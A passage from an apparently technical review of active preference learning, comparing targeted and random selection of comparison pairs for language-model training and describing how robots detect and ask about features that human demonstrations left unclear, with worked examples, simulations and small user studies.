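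One rule, InfoMax, picks the pair for which the learner is least certain about the probability of each answer. The researchers' own rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair that could plausibly have the largest difference in reward. Uncertainty still affects its choice, since it would pick a pair whose difference lies between 0 and 4 over one whose difference lies between 2 and 3. Another of their rules draws two random samples from the learner's posterior and pairs the best response according to one with the worst according to the other.

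Both of their rules outperformed random pairs and InfoMax on average, whether the labels trained a reward model or a language model. They also matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. That figure comes from comparisons with methods that choose pairs by a fixed procedure, so it does not measure how much less data the rules need than random pairs alone.

The 30 models varied widely in ability, so a large predicted gap probably often reflected a real difference in quality. In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, one model wrote both responses, so a wide gap in its implicit reward may have reflected little more than the model's own quirks. Neither study tested this explanation.

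### Why the results conflict

The five studies that compare targeted with random selection on one model's responses or on stored pairs differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What the rule favours | Responses | What the labels train | Labels | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Unpredictable prompts, then wide margins | Fresh | Language model | 625 steps in batches of 64 | Reward models and GPT-5 |
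| Lin and colleagues | Pairs that would change the model in new ways | Fresh | Language model | 50 per round | Reward models |
| Mehta and colleagues, main experiment | Prompts whose best response is unclear | Fresh | Language model | Thousands | GPT-4o-mini |
| Shen and colleagues | Varied and undecided pairs | Written in advance | Small reward model | 125 to 1,000 per round | Reward models |
| Zhao and Jun | Pairs whose winner is in doubt | Stored | Linear reward model | 50 per round | People |

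The selection rule is the best-supported explanation. Lin and colleagues changed only the rule and found that selecting for wide margins could do worse than random selection, while their own gradient rule did better. Their results are therefore partly consistent with those of Oh and colleagues. But nobody has tried the gradient rule in Oh and colleagues' setting, so it might fail there too.

Oh and colleagues instead attribute their result to their pool of fresh responses, but fresh responses alone cannot explain the conflicting results, since both Lin and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues found gains with them. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by applying the same rule to fresh and stored responses with everything else equal.

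*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of fresh responses and targeting. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated people's choices with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each query, one version chose two of 16 fresh responses at random, while another chose two using an ensemble's uncertainty. The targeted version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional method with 200,000, but the conventional method took all its responses from the starting model. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore combines the effects of fresh responses, frequent updates, a change to the training rule and targeting, which the researchers credit with part of the reduction.

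The benefit of targeting may also depend on which model the labels train. A small reward model on fixed embeddings is close to the linear setting in which researchers have proved that targeting works, whereas training the whole language model changes its responses and its features together. Asghari and colleagues found that updating the language model without a reward model was not competitive with their approach, but they were comparing training methods, not ways of choosing pairs. Lin and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues both found gains from targeting with DPO, so targeting doesn't require a separate reward model.

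The label budget could matter if targeting mainly speeds up early learning, because random selection might then catch up by the time researchers compare the final models. This would fit the results on Llama-2 summaries, where the methods converged, but Mehta and colleagues saw their method's advantage grow later in training. Differences in the models and tasks also make it hard to compare budgets across studies.

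Researchers have tested the choice of judge more thoroughly. Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for active selection with any of the judge families, although individual results varied considerably between judges. A poor judge is therefore unlikely to explain their negative result. A poor judge could still inflate positive results in other studies, especially when the same reward model supplies the labels and scores the outcome. Zhao and Jun avoided this problem because people supplied their labels and two separate reward models judged the selected responses.

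Small numbers of runs weaken the evidence on both sides. With three runs per method and a typical spread of 3 percentage points, win rates would need to differ by about 7 points to stand out from chance, so Oh and colleagues could have missed a modest gain. But noise cannot explain all their results. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with active ones, and the runs for each method differed by only about a point.

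Targeting may help stronger models less. Oh and colleagues propose this, reasoning that such models already contain most of the knowledge they need and that training only has to adjust their style. Lin and colleagues observe that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models and on noisy data. Neither group isolated the effect of a model's strength, and Oh and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters.

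The best pairs to use may also depend on the model. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different examples and then gave both the same three sets of preference data. The set that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. A rule for choosing pairs that works on one model may therefore need retesting on another.

### The cost of choosing

Random selection takes almost no computation. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, a full cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with the active method, or about 20.2 times as long. The extra time went to generating candidate responses and calculating their scores.

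An extra three minutes of selection per cycle is easier to justify when a person supplies the labels than when an AI judge does. If each cycle requires 64 labels and a person needs a minute for each, labeling takes 64 minutes. Saving three labels would then make up for the extra 172 seconds of computing, even if computer time cost as much as the person's. An AI judge might label the whole batch in seconds, and then selection would take far longer than labeling. The method that Oh and colleagues tested would be hard to justify in either case, because it did not reliably save labels.

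The gradient rule needs even more computation per candidate than the wide-margin rule. Both run each response through the model, but the gradient rule also works backwards through it to find how each response would change the model's weights. Lin and colleagues reduce the work by calculating gradients for only a small set of added weights and compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers. Performance got worse with fewer numbers and did not improve with more. They argue that people's time usually costs much more than the extra computation.

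Selecting questions takes much less computation when the language model stays fixed, because the learner can calculate every embedding once and reuse it. Shen and colleagues could retrain their small reward model on 10,000 labels in a few minutes. Finding the batch with the largest determinant would still require searching an enormous number of combinations, so they estimate how much each pair contributes to the determinant of the whole pool and choose the pairs that contribute most. This method is fast enough to choose questions while a person is using the system.

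## Asking about a feature the demonstrations left unclear

When a learner asks someone to compare two paths or two responses, the person usually doesn't know what the learner is unsure about. In Merker and colleagues' *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot names the unclear feature and requests new demonstrations that focus on it, a method called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ). Their simulations compare ASQ with requests that name a random feature, so they are the most direct test of whether a robot gains by identifying the unclear feature instead of guessing.

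### How neglect shows up in demonstrations

ASQ relies on the demonstration model that gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, β. Suppose the arm can take only four paths, with the cup either level (scoring 1) or tilted (0) and the arm either far from the laptop (1) or near it (0). The person cares equally about both features, and each has a weight of 1. While demonstrating, they watch the cup closely (β = 3) and ignore the laptop (β = 0).

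| Path | Probability of demonstrating it |
|---|---|
| Cup level, far from laptop | 47.6% |
| Cup level, near laptop | 47.6% |
| Cup tilted, far from laptop | 2.4% |
| Cup tilted, near laptop | 2.4% |

The cup is level in 95% of demonstrations, while the arm passes far from the laptop in only half. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.045 for the cup and 0.25 for the laptop. If the person had paid attention to both, each variance would be 0.045.

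A standard learner that assumes β = 3 for both features would give the laptop a weight of zero, because an attentive person who was indifferent to the laptop would split evenly between near and far. ASQ treats the high variance as a reason to ask the person about the laptop.

### From variance to a diagnosis

A variance is hard to interpret by itself because distance and tilt have different scales, and some features vary a lot even when the person is careful. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate what attention and neglect look like for each feature. For every subset of the features, they generate 20 demonstrations from a simulated person who attends only to that subset, with β set to 80 for those features and zero for the rest. Four features have 16 subsets, and the simulated person attends to the laptop in eight of them.

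The researchers draw ten demonstrations at random from each set of 20 and calculate the variance of each feature, 500 times in all. The variances from the eight subsets that include the laptop form a reference distribution for an attended laptop, and those from the other eight form one for a neglected laptop. They fit a chi-squared curve, a standard shape for sample variances, to each distribution.

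The robot then considers every set of features that the person might have neglected:

P(set | variances) ∝ P(set) × product over features of P(variance of feature i | attended or neglected)

Suppose the reference distributions give these likelihoods for the variances in a person's demonstrations:

| Feature | Likelihood if attended | Likelihood if neglected |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.1 | 0.8 |
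| Distance from bystander | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Height above table | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Cup upright | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the person neglected only the laptop, the combined likelihood is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.30. If they neglected the laptop and the bystander, it is about 0.15, and if they neglected nothing, about 0.04. If all 16 sets are equally likely at the start, the probabilities are 41%, 21% and 5%. ASQ picks the most likely set and asks about the laptop. It doesn't use the probability itself, so it would ask the same question whether that set was 41% or 99% likely.

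Ten demonstrations give only a rough estimate of a variance. For values that follow a bell curve, the typical error is about 47% of the true variance. The fivefold difference in the cup example would usually be visible, but it would be harder to tell if a person was only slightly less careful about the laptop.

The formula also assumes that the features vary independently once the robot knows which ones the person attended to. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. If the laptop sits beside the bystander, for instance, a person who thinks only about the bystander will also keep a steady distance from the laptop. Because that distance has low variance, the robot may not ask about the laptop, which could matter if someone later moves it.

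Demonstrations can also leave a feature unclear because it hardly changes during teaching. Merker and colleagues give the example of obstacles at the edge of the workspace. Such a feature has low variance, which the detector treats as a sign of careful teaching. ASQ is therefore better suited to finding features that people handled inconsistently than features that the demonstrations never tested.

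### Filtering out irrelevant features

Features that the person doesn't care about also vary widely, so without a filter, the robot might ask how to handle its distance from the apple. The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight.

Merker and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.2, to shorten the list of features before the robot looks for neglected ones. They give it a description of the task and the full list, and ask about each feature separately. The model must mark a feature as relevant only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and as irrelevant if this is unclear. The robot then drops every feature marked irrelevant.

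This avoids many pointless questions, but the robot cannot recover from a wrong exclusion. Suppose someone with a nut allergy wants their coffee kept away from a bowl of nuts. A typical person would not care how close they are, so the model would probably exclude the bowl, and the robot would never ask about it.

The idea of having a language model rate relevance comes from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to guess an unstated preference and then select the features that mattered for it. The system gave each guess a probability, and if the probabilities were too evenly spread, it asked the person for their preference. For preferences that a model could hardly know, such as a favourite food, robots trained with the person's answer succeeded more often than robots trained on the model's best guess. ASQ has no similar fallback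 for features whose relevance is uncertain.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, measured how accurate such judgements are in another coffee-carrying task. They gave GPT-4o a user's instruction and asked it which of 19 numbers describing the robot and its surroundings were relevant. With clear instructions, such as "stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o found all the relevant numbers, but about 21% of the numbers it selected were irrelevant. With ambiguous instructions, such as "stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and 47% of the numbers it selected were irrelevant.

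Hwang and colleagues also found that deleting all the numbers the model had marked as irrelevant gave poor results, especially with more demonstrations. They got better results by keeping all the numbers and penalizing the learner for relying on the ones marked irrelevant. ASQ deletes the marked numbers. Its error rate could be higher or lower than theirs, because ASQ uses a newer model but doesn't give that model any instruction from the user.

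The filter can only remove features from an existing list. Merker and colleagues assume that a complete list is available. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the opposite problem by having a language model propose features missing from the reward function.

### Naming the feature and learning from the answer

Once the robot has a diagnosis, it fills in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks the person to demonstrate the task again with that feature in mind.

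The request is meant to show whether the person overlooked a feature or doesn't care about it. If they care about the laptop but were watching the cup, naming the laptop raises its β, and they should start to keep the arm away from it. If they don't care, the laptop's weight is zero, and the distance should keep varying even when they pay attention to it. Merker and colleagues did not test the second case, because all four relevant features mattered to their simulated people and they told their study participants to care about all four. A real person who doesn't care about the laptop might still keep the arm away from it because the robot mentioned it.

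In the new demonstrations, a person who is concentrating on the laptop may tilt the cup more than before. If the learner treats all the demonstrations alike, it will take the new ones as evidence that the cup matters less than it does, and will still take the old ones as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter.

ASQ therefore uses different coefficients for the two sets. For the initial demonstrations, β is low for the neglected features and high for the others. For the new ones, it is high for the features the robot named and low for the rest. The robot looks for a single set of weights w that minimizes

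Loss(w) = [n₀ L₀(w) + n₁ L₁(w)] / (n₀ + n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of initial and new demonstrations. Each L measures how poorly the weights explain one set, using that set's coefficients:

L(w) = log Z(w, β) − average over the set of [β₁w₁φ₁(ξ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(ξ)]

The second term lowers the loss when the demonstrated paths score well. Z sums the exponential of the same score over all possible paths, so the weights have to favour the demonstrated paths over other paths.

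In the four-path example, suppose the person gives ten initial demonstrations and then five in which they watch only the laptop (β = 3) and ignore the cup (β = 0). A learner that assumed β = 3 for both features throughout would estimate weights of about 0.47 for the cup and 0.21 for the laptop, although the person cares about them equally. With the correct β values, the learner recovers a weight of 1 for both, using the first ten demonstrations for the cup and the last five for the laptop.

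That result depends on knowing how carefully the person attended to the named feature. If their β for the laptop was really 1.5, the learner would halve its estimate of the laptop's weight. No demonstration in this example could reveal the mistake, because the person never considers both features at once. Merker and colleagues chose the high and low values by testing them on simulated people.

A wrong diagnosis also affects the weighting. If the robot asks about the cup by mistake, it discards the good evidence about the cup in the initial demonstrations and collects five new demonstrations to replace it. It still assumes that the person attended to the laptop, so the laptop's weight stays at zero. In an October 2026 follow-up, Merker and colleagues report that the detector sometimes flags features that the person taught well, and that these errors carry over into later learning.

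### Simulated tests against random features

The main simulations used a seven-joint robot arm and 50,000 paths for carrying a cup across a table. The simulated person gave ten initial demonstrations that completely neglected one or two of the four relevant features, then up to five more in response to the robot's requests. The researchers averaged the normalized reward of the 20 test paths that the learned reward function ranked highest. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

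Merker and colleagues compared ASQ with the two random baselines and an oracle. One baseline drew new features for each request, while the other drew them once and kept them. Both baselines named as many features as the person had neglected. The oracle always named the right features.

With one neglected feature, ASQ learned faster and reached a higher final reward than both random baselines, whether that feature was the cup, the bystander or the laptop. It also performed nearly as well as the oracle. The two differ only in how they identify neglected features, so this suggests that ASQ's detector was usually right.

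With four features, on average only 1.25 of a random baseline's five new demonstrations concern the neglected feature, compared with all five of ASQ's if its diagnosis is correct.

Height above the table was the exception to the usual pattern. The reward was already high before the robot asked anything, because a simulated person who attended to the other three features tended to produce paths that were also good on height. The robot therefore had little to gain from asking, even though the demonstrations contained little information about how much height mattered. The detector cannot recognize such cases because it checks only whether a feature is unclear, not how much reward the robot would lose by leaving it unclear. Like information gain, the detector can lead to questions that barely change the robot's behaviour.

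ASQ also did better than the random baselines for all six pairs of neglected features, but its advantage varied from pair to pair. Guessing is easier in this setting because a robot that names two of the four features at random in each request has a 94% chance of naming each neglected feature at least once in five requests, though not necessarily in the same request.

The researchers then added the four irrelevant objects to the list. With one neglected feature, ASQ again did better than both random baselines, particularly after the first few new demonstrations. With two neglected features, it matched or beat them for every pair. If a random baseline named only irrelevant objects, the simulated person repeated their original behaviour. The researchers considered this more generous than assuming the person would optimize for something they didn't care about.

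This larger test does not show how much the detector contributed, because only ASQ used a language model to filter the features. The random baselines drew from all eight features, so half of their single-feature requests concerned an irrelevant object. A random learner using the filtered list would have named the neglected feature twice as often. The four-feature experiments are better evidence for the detector because they used no filter.

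In a much simpler test, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid towards a goal while avoiding an obstacle. With only two features to choose from, ASQ matched the oracle, and the random baselines levelled off at lower rewards.

The simulations are good evidence that naming the neglected feature is more useful than naming a random one, at least when the person ignores that feature completely. They are weaker evidence that the detector would work on real people, because the researchers built its reference distributions from simulated people who either attended to a feature or ignored it entirely, and then tested it on more simulated people of the same kind. They published the results as curves and gave no overall figure for the improvement.

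### Twelve people teaching a real arm

The user study tested whether people give more useful demonstrations when the robot names the unclear feature. Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics, and repeated these aims before each part of the study.

Every participant taught the robot under three conditions, in varying order:

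- **Unguided.** The robot asked for a demonstration and gave no further information.
- **Rollout.** The robot first carried the mug in the way it had learned so far, then asked for a demonstration.
- **Explanation.** The robot said which feature it was uncertain about and asked for a demonstration focusing on that feature.

In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a task that left the distance from a person unclear and three for a task that left the distance from the laptop unclear. That made 216 demonstrations in total. The researchers combined each set of three with the same fixed set of initial demonstrations, so participants were filling a gap in someone else's demonstrations.

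| Result | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in normalized reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Tasks where people reported emphasizing only the unclear feature | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Tasks where they reported emphasizing it along with others | 20 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Tasks where they reported emphasizing only other features | 4 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
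| Average workload, from 0 to 100 | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Average length of a demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| People who preferred the condition | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The reward improved significantly more with an explanation than in either of the other two conditions, but the gain was only about 2% of the range between the worst and best test paths. In the other conditions, the new demonstrations made the learned behaviour slightly worse.

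Watching the robot was a poor way to find out which feature the demonstrations had left unclear. After watching a rollout, people overlooked that feature in nine of the 24 tasks, compared with four when they had no guidance. One motion can look wrong in several ways, and the viewer has to work out which of them comes from something the robot hasn't learned.

The differences in workload, demonstration length and preference were not statistically significant. Some people who preferred the rollout liked having a specific path to correct. One person who preferred no guidance said that knowing what confused the robot meant having to think harder about how to explain it. Everyone gave the same number of demonstrations in every condition, so the study could not show whether explanations would let people stop sooner.

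### The weighting made most of the difference

The conditions differed in both what the robot said and how it learned. The researchers used the special weighting only in the explanation condition, because only that condition gave good reason to believe that the person had focused on a particular feature. In the other conditions, the robot treated all demonstrations alike.

When Merker and colleagues removed the weighting from the explanation condition, its average change in reward fell from +0.021 to −0.017, which was about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the explanation condition still did best, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it doesn't establish that an explanation leads people to give better demonstrations when the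 robot learns from them in the same way in every condition.

Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting depends on the explanation, since a robot that has not named a feature cannot assume that the person focused on it. This is a good reason to evaluate the two together. But a robot that suspected a problem with the laptop could discount the laptop evidence in the initial demonstrations without telling anyone, and then assume that the person attended to everything in the new ones. The researchers did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires speaking to the person.

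The explanations did change how people taught. When the robot asked about the bystander, participants varied more in how they handled the other features. Compared with the unguided condition, the standard deviation was 3.4 times as large for laptop distance and 1.9 times as large for the cup's angle. This fits the assumption that people pay less attention to features the robot has not named.

People still disagreed about how to handle a feature after it was named. In the bystander task, the standard deviation of distance from the bystander rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with an explanation. Merker and colleagues found that people had interpreted the request in two ways. Some showed the robot a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than in the other conditions, while others kept it as far away as possible. The average distance hardly changed. These figures describe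 differences between participants, so each person could still have been consistent. But a learner that assumes "farther is better" would misinterpret the people who demonstrated a safe distance. The researchers suggest showing people a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

The reminders may also have reduced the benefit of an explanation. People who had just heard all four aims kept nearly the same average distance from the bystander without guidance (0.412) as with an explanation (0.418). Someone who had forgotten about the bystander might have benefited more from hearing the feature named.

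### Comparisons the study did not make

In the explanation condition, the robot always named the correct feature because the researchers supplied it. The study therefore shows what can happen after the correct feature is named, but not how often the detector would identify it from a real person's demonstrations. Participants never heard the robot name a random feature, so the comparison between targeted and random features comes entirely from simulated people.

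Neither the simulations nor the study included exhaustive querying. With four relevant features and five requests, a robot could ask about every feature once and have one request left over. It would reach a single neglected feature after 2.5 requests on average, and after four at most, without a detector. ASQ would reach that feature on the first request if its diagnosis was right, and could then use the other four requests on the same feature, but it might never reach the feature if the diagnosis was wrong.

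Merker and colleagues propose another option, in which the robot names the unclear features and asks whether they matter before requesting any demonstrations. A person who didn't care about the laptop could then say so instead of guiding the arm across the table several more times.

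## Aiming comparisons at the unclear features

Asking for more demonstrations relies on someone who has already struggled to show a feature clearly. In Merker and colleagues' *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot asks for comparisons instead. It uses its diagnosis of the neglected features to correct the posterior from which it chooses comparisons, and then to tell the person what to look at.

### Starting from flawed demonstrations

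The usual way to combine demonstrations and comparisons is to fit a posterior to the demonstrations and then refine it with comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a learner that chooses comparisons by information gain learns at least as much in this order as in the reverse, because it can use the demonstrations to choose its comparisons. In their simulations, a learner with one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as one with no demonstration and 20 to 35 comparisons, depending on the task.

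The proof assumes that people demonstrate in the way the learner's model predicts. In a reaching task with a simulated arm, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, starting with three demonstrations was worse than starting with one, though still better than starting with none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that the extra, poor-quality demonstrations made the learner more confident in weights far from the true ones.

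Neglecting a feature has a similar effect, because a standard learner wrongly treats neglect as indifference. Suppose the laptop's true weight is 0.5, but the demonstrations lead the learner to estimate 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10. With β = 1, an estimate that precise carries about as much evidence as 45 answered comparisons between paths three units apart in laptop distance. The person's correct answers have to outweigh that evidence before the arm behaves properly.

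The false confidence also makes the learner less likely to select a question that compares a near path with a far one. The learner predicts that people will choose almost at random between them, so the question has little expected information gain.

### The informed prior

Merker and colleagues correct the posterior before the first comparison and call the result an informed prior. A prior is the learner's probabilities before it receives any answers.

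The robot begins by sorting the features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant, using the variance test and the language model filter from the earlier work. It also draws sample weights from the posterior and summarizes them as a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. It then edits this summary to produce

P(w) ∝ exp(−½ (w − m)ᵀ Λ (w − m))

where m is the centre of the distribution and Λ, the precision matrix, expresses how firmly the prior holds each weight near that centre. For a single weight, precision is one divided by the variance.

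For the well-taught features, the robot keeps the mean and covariance it learned from the demonstrations. For the neglected features, it sets the mean and precision to zero. This makes the prior over their weights flat, so everything the robot learns about those weights must come from the comparisons. The robot also removes any correlation between the two groups of features.

For an irrelevant feature, the centre is zero and the precision is

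λ = c × τ

where τ is the median precision of the well-taught features. The robot puts the same relevance question to GPT-5.2 ten times, and c is the share of the answers that call the feature irrelevant. If nine of the ten do, c is 0.9.

The table applies these edits to an invented example. The last two columns give the information gain from comparing two paths that differ by three units in that feature alone, with β = 1.

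| Feature | Diagnosis | Weight from demonstrations | Weight in informed prior | Gain before correction (bits) | Gain after correction (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright | Well taught | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Height above table | Well taught | −0.40 ± 0.10 | −0.40 ± 0.10 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Distance from laptop | Neglected | 0.05 ± 0.10 | Anywhere from −0.69 to 0.69 | 0.016 | 0.20 |
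| Distance from apple | Irrelevant (9 of 10 votes) | 0.15 ± 0.12 | 0 ± 0.11 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

The weight on the laptop feature is limited because the whole weight vector can have a length of at most 1. With the other weights at their central values, the laptop weight's magnitude can be at most 0.69.

Before the correction, the best of these four questions is about the apple, which the person doesn't care about. The arm happened to stay away from it in a few demonstrations, and the learner took this coincidence as weak evidence of a preference. After the correction, the laptop question has more than ten times the information gain of any other. Once the prior is right, ordinary information gain selects questions about neglected features, so Merker and colleagues don't need a special rule to find them.

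This method starts the weights of irrelevant features near zero, whereas the earlier method deleted those features. A weight near zero can still change if enough answers contradict it, so a person with a nut allergy has some chance of teaching the arm to avoid the bowl of nuts. The chance is small because the learner is unlikely to ask about the bowl.

Repeated votes may also be a poor measure of a language model's confidence. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) had a language model estimate a new user's preferences before the user had made any choices. They tried setting the width of the prior from the spread of repeated estimates, but the resulting prior was far too narrow to learn from. The spread reflected randomness in the model's text generation and gave little indication of how uncertain the model should be about the user. The cap at τ limits this problem for the robot,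 since even a unanimous vote makes it no more certain about an irrelevant feature than about a typical well-taught one.

### Telling the person what to compare

The second use of the diagnosis is to show the person a message before the comparisons. For example, the message says that the robot is uncertain about distance to the laptop and asks the person to focus on this when comparing the two paths. An earlier study, *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), found that people can infer what a robot is learning from the questions it asks, but with this message they don't have to.

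Merker and colleagues also change the model of how people answer, giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢ[φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)]))

Every feature has the same β unless there is a message, in which case the features it names keep that value and the others get zero. The learner then models the answer as depending only on the named features. If the message names only distance from the laptop, a comparison between two paths that are equally far from it has no information gain, even if the paths differ in other ways.

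Suppose path A is two units better than path B on laptop distance and three units worse on keeping the cup upright, and the true weights are 0.5 and 0.6. Someone who considers both features finds A worse by 0.8 and picks it 31% of the time. Someone who considers only the laptop finds A better by 1.0 and picks it 73% of the time.

The second person's answer is easier to interpret, but only if they ignored the cup. If a person hears the message and still picks B because of the cup, the learner treats the choice as evidence that the person wants the arm near the laptop. Ignoring the cup may be hard. In interviews for *FARPLS* (2024), a system that helps people compare robot trajectories, most participants considered their criteria in a hierarchical order, and someone who ranks spilled coffee first may be reluctant to ignore it.

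*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) studied learners that choose their own questions using a wrong model. Their predictions of people's preferences could become much worse, but less so when the model allowed for more noise in the answers. Setting β to exactly zero does not account for someone who only partly follows the instruction.

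### Twenty simulated configurations

The main simulations used a seven-joint arm in two scenes. One was the coffee task. In the other, the arm carried a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. The four relevant features in this scene were distance from the stove, distance from the person, clearance below the rack, and whether the utensil pointed at the person. Each scene also had four irrelevant objects.

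As in the earlier simulations, a simulated person's ten demonstrations neglected one or two of the four relevant features. This gave ten configurations per scene (four single features and six pairs), or 20 in all, and the researchers ran each with five random seeds. The comparisons came from a training set of 30,000 paths, and the score was again normalized reward.

The standard learner used the uncorrected posterior and chose comparisons by information gain. The informed prior beat it by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, averaged over all 20 configurations. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the simulated person had neglected both their distance from the arm and the direction of the utensil.

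A better starting point should give the learner an early lead. Arcanjo and colleagues found something similar in seven datasets of people's choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Before the learner had seen any of the user's choices, its predictions were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate with the language model's prior than with an uninformed one.

Two other learners help explain the gain. One corrected only the irrelevant features and did better than the standard learner but worse than the full informed prior, so removing the misleading evidence about neglected features also matters. The other used the bell-shaped summary without any edits and did worse than the standard learner, because the summary loses detail. The edits have to make up for that loss before they produce any gain over the standard learner.

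A learner called Targeted tests whether aiming the questions is enough. It keeps the uncorrected posterior but scores each comparison only by what the answer would reveal about the neglected features. The learner with the informed prior recovered the reward faster than Targeted did. In the example above, Targeted would ask about the laptop instead of the apple, but it would still start with a false estimate, held as firmly as if 45 answers supported it, which the new answers would have to overcome.

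The learner with the informed prior also learned faster than one that drew its comparisons uniformly at random. This is weaker evidence for targeting than it seems, because the random learner appears to have started from the uncorrected posterior, which may have slowed it down as well as its choice of questions. Testing a random learner with the informed prior would separate the two effects, but Merker and colleagues do not describe such a test.

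### A knife, a stove and a cat

Merker and colleagues then tried the learned rewards on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. The arm had to keep away from the stove and a cat, and avoid pointing the blade at the cat. Each learner was trained in a simulated copy of the kitchen with ten comparisons, and the real arm followed only the paths that each learner ranked highest.

When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard and random learners both moved the knife closer to it, and when the demonstrations had neglected the stove, both passed closer to the stove. The learner with the informed prior kept clear of both. Its advantage in the stove case looked smaller on the real arm than in the reward scores, because the stove feature measures distance to the centre of the cooktop, so a path can score well while passing near the edge of a large stove.

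All the learners did about equally well when the neglected feature was the direction of the blade. The simulated paths included many knife angles, so the robot could learn something about direction from almost any pair. Fewer paths stayed clear of both the stove and the cat, partly because the kitchen was small, so useful comparisons between the two distances were rare. This fits Oh and colleagues' explanation of why random pairs worked well with language models.

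A selection rule can only choose comparisons that are already in the pool. *CRED* (2026) addresses this by letting the learner redesign the environment. In each round, the learner selects an environment, generates two paths in it, and asks the person to compare them. The same path can have different features in different environments, so a robot that can't easily test how a person weighs the stove against the cat in one kitchen could ask about paths in a different kitchen.

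### When the diagnosis is wrong

The informed prior depends on the robot sorting the features correctly. In the coffee task, Merker and colleagues found that the robot wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as unclear when the neglected one was height above the table. The learner then started with a lower reward than an oracle that knew the right features, and the gap was visible in the average results.

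Suppose the robot wrongly flags the cup in the earlier example. It replaces a good estimate of 0.60 with a flat prior centred on zero, so at first it ignores tilt when ranking paths. A few answers would show that the person wants the cup level, but the robot would need about 90 comparisons like those in the table to become as sure of the weight as it was before.

The opposite mistake could be harder to correct. If the robot fails to flag the laptop, it treats its false estimate as well taught and seldom asks about it. A message about some other feature makes this worse, because the learner then assumes that laptop distance has no influence on the person's answers, so those answers cannot correct the estimate.

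Once the comparisons begin, the robot never revises its sorting of the features. Merker and colleagues suggest updating it as people answer, which might help with both mistakes. For example, if people kept choosing paths far from a laptop that the robot had classed as unimportant, the robot could move the laptop to the neglected group.

### Why narrow attention can hurt later

In the simulations, the message had mixed effects even when the diagnosis was right. With two neglected features, learners that used the informed prior performed about equally well with or without the message. With one neglected feature, the learner that used the message reached its best performance after a few comparisons and then got worse as it asked for more.

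The decline comes from the limit on the length of the weight vector. Every answer concerns the laptop, so the learner becomes more certain of the laptop's weight, and its estimate of that weight moves away from zero. Suppose the estimate reaches 0.8. The weights on the cup and height can then have a combined length of at most 0.6, but they began at 0.60 and −0.40, with a combined length of 0.72. If they shrink in proportion, they become 0.50 and −0.33, even though the person has said nothing to suggest that the cup matters less.

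The answers show that the person wants the arm far from the laptop, but not how much tilt they would accept to get it there. A comparison that trades distance against tilt would show this if the person weighed both, but the message instructs them not to. When two features are unclear, the answers at least show how the person weighs one against the other, which may be why the learner's performance did not decline in that case.

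With the message added, the standard learner levelled off at a lower reward than it reached without one, even when the message named the right features. This happened in both scenes and with either one or two neglected features. The learner's posterior still contained accidental preferences about apples and forks, and answers that depended only on the named features could not directly correct them.

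Merker and colleagues propose asking the person to consider more features as the unclear ones become clear. The robot might ask about the laptop alone for the first few comparisons, then about the laptop and the cup together. This would be easy to simulate, but they warn that changing the instructions partway through might confuse real people, and they leave the idea for later work.

### Twelve people answering comparisons

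The user study crossed the two components in a 2×2 design. Twelve people each taught the coffee task with either the uncorrected posterior or the informed prior, and with or without the message, in all four combinations. In each condition, they answered ten comparisons for a task whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten for a task whose demonstrations had neglected the person beside the table, for a total of 80 answers per participant.

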